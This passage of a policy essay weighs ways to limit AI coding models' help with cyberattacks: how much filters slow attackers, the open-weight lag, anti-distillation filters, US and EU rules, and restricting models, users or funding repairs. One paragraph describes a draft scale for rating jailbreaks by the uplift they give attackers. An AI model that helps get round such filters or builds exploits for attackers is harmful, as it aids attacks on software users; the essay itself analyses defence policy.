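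So a restriction removes only the advantage that the restricted model has over the attacker's next choice. In the earlier example, the lone attacker loses help with a third of the coding. If an unfiltered model doubles the speed of that part, the new time is 0.4 + 0.2/2 + 0.4/3 = 0.63, and the speed-up is 1.58. The filter then lowers the attacker's speed by about 5%, compared with 18% when no other model was available.

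Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks accounts for this by measuring, among other things, how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The draft gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. This would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it scores zero today because every scanner detects it.

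How long a restriction matters therefore depends on how far open-weight models lag, and the lag differs by skill. It appears small for finding flaws. Kimi K2.7, from a family of models whose weights are public, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 in the Amazon case. The startup AISLE has claimed that even some small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. But recognizing a flaw in code that someone has already selected is easier than finding it in a whole product.

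The lag is probably longer for building exploits. By a rough estimate from Epoch's index, a model that kept to the trend would reach Mythos Preview's level about 7 months after April 2026, in November, with an uncertainty range of July 2026 to May 2027. Open-weight models tend to run behind that trend, so they would reach that level later.

Companies can try to lengthen the lag by limiting distillation, a way to build a cheap copy of a strong model by training a new model on its answers. Fable 5's filters redirect requests to Opus 4.8 when they look like large-scale distillation, and Sonnet 5.5 has similar protection. This could slow copying, but it doesn't stop developers from reaching the same skill by training good coding models of their own, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

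### What the authorities require

The main general measure in the United States is an executive order of June 2, 2026. It set up a voluntary framework for companies to share frontier models with the government before release, and provided for a clearinghouse through which agencies handle information on vulnerabilities. Anthropic has promised the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both. Unlike the framework, the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were binding. They lasted 18 days and showed that the government can take a coding assistant off the market within a day. Anthropic now wants clear rules, set by law, that apply equally to all frontier developers.

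The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act's code of practice lists help with cyberattacks among the risks to assess. These duties still apply if a company publishes a model's weights, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines.

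Neither system specifies which coding requests a company must refuse, so the company still chooses its filter and decides who counts as a defender. European rules could apply to a foreign developer that offers an open-weight model in Europe, but not to an attacker who has already downloaded the model.

### Restricting models, restricting users or paying for repairs

People who agree on most of this evidence still disagree about what to do.

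Some people would keep the models that are best at building exploits out of general use, or remove that skill before release. Mythos Preview made its clearest advance in building exploits, and Epoch expects that if such abilities became widely available, defenders would have to patch much faster to prevent a big rise in successful attacks. Even a few months' delay gives defenders time to prepare. But models also gain this skill as they improve generally. Opus 5.5 reached the Mythos level as an ordinary coding model, so a strict limit on capability would soon hold back the assistants that defenders use to write and repair software.

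Others would restrict by user. Under differential access, defenders get stronger tools than the public, or get them sooner. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, describes Glasswing as a program of this kind and urges governments to treat AI's growing cyber skills as an urgent national security risk. The case for differential access is that only a user's identity and authorization distinguish a hired tester from a thief. Verifying users also keeps a strong tool in use instead of withholding it from everyone. But this approach favors organizations that already have credentials, staff and good security. Without programs that pass the benefit on through suppliers, it could widen the gap between leading and trailing organizations that Murphy and Stone worry about.

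The remaining option is to leave coding help open and focus on patching and review. Its supporters can point out that attackers and administrators ask for the same scripts, that weaker models already find many of the same flaws as stronger ones, and that the bottleneck for defenders is installing fixes. Security specialists have long held that finding flaws and reporting them responsibly does more good than harm, a view Anthropic endorses. On this argument, Glasswing's budget was lopsided, with $100 million in model usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source maintainers, who had to deal with many of the results.

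The strongest models still seem better at building exploits than any model an attacker can download, so a narrow filter on that task, with exceptions for verified users, delays a real gain for attackers and has little effect on ordinary developers. Attackers have plenty of substitutes for help with writing scripts, explaining code and finding bugs in one's own source, so restricting those uses would mostly burden the people who maintain the software. Funding maintainers to make repairs is compatible with either rule, and it is the only one of the three approaches that still helps once open-weight models catch up. However, it would not stop an attacker who uses an unreported flaw, and it would take years to reach every neglected firewall.
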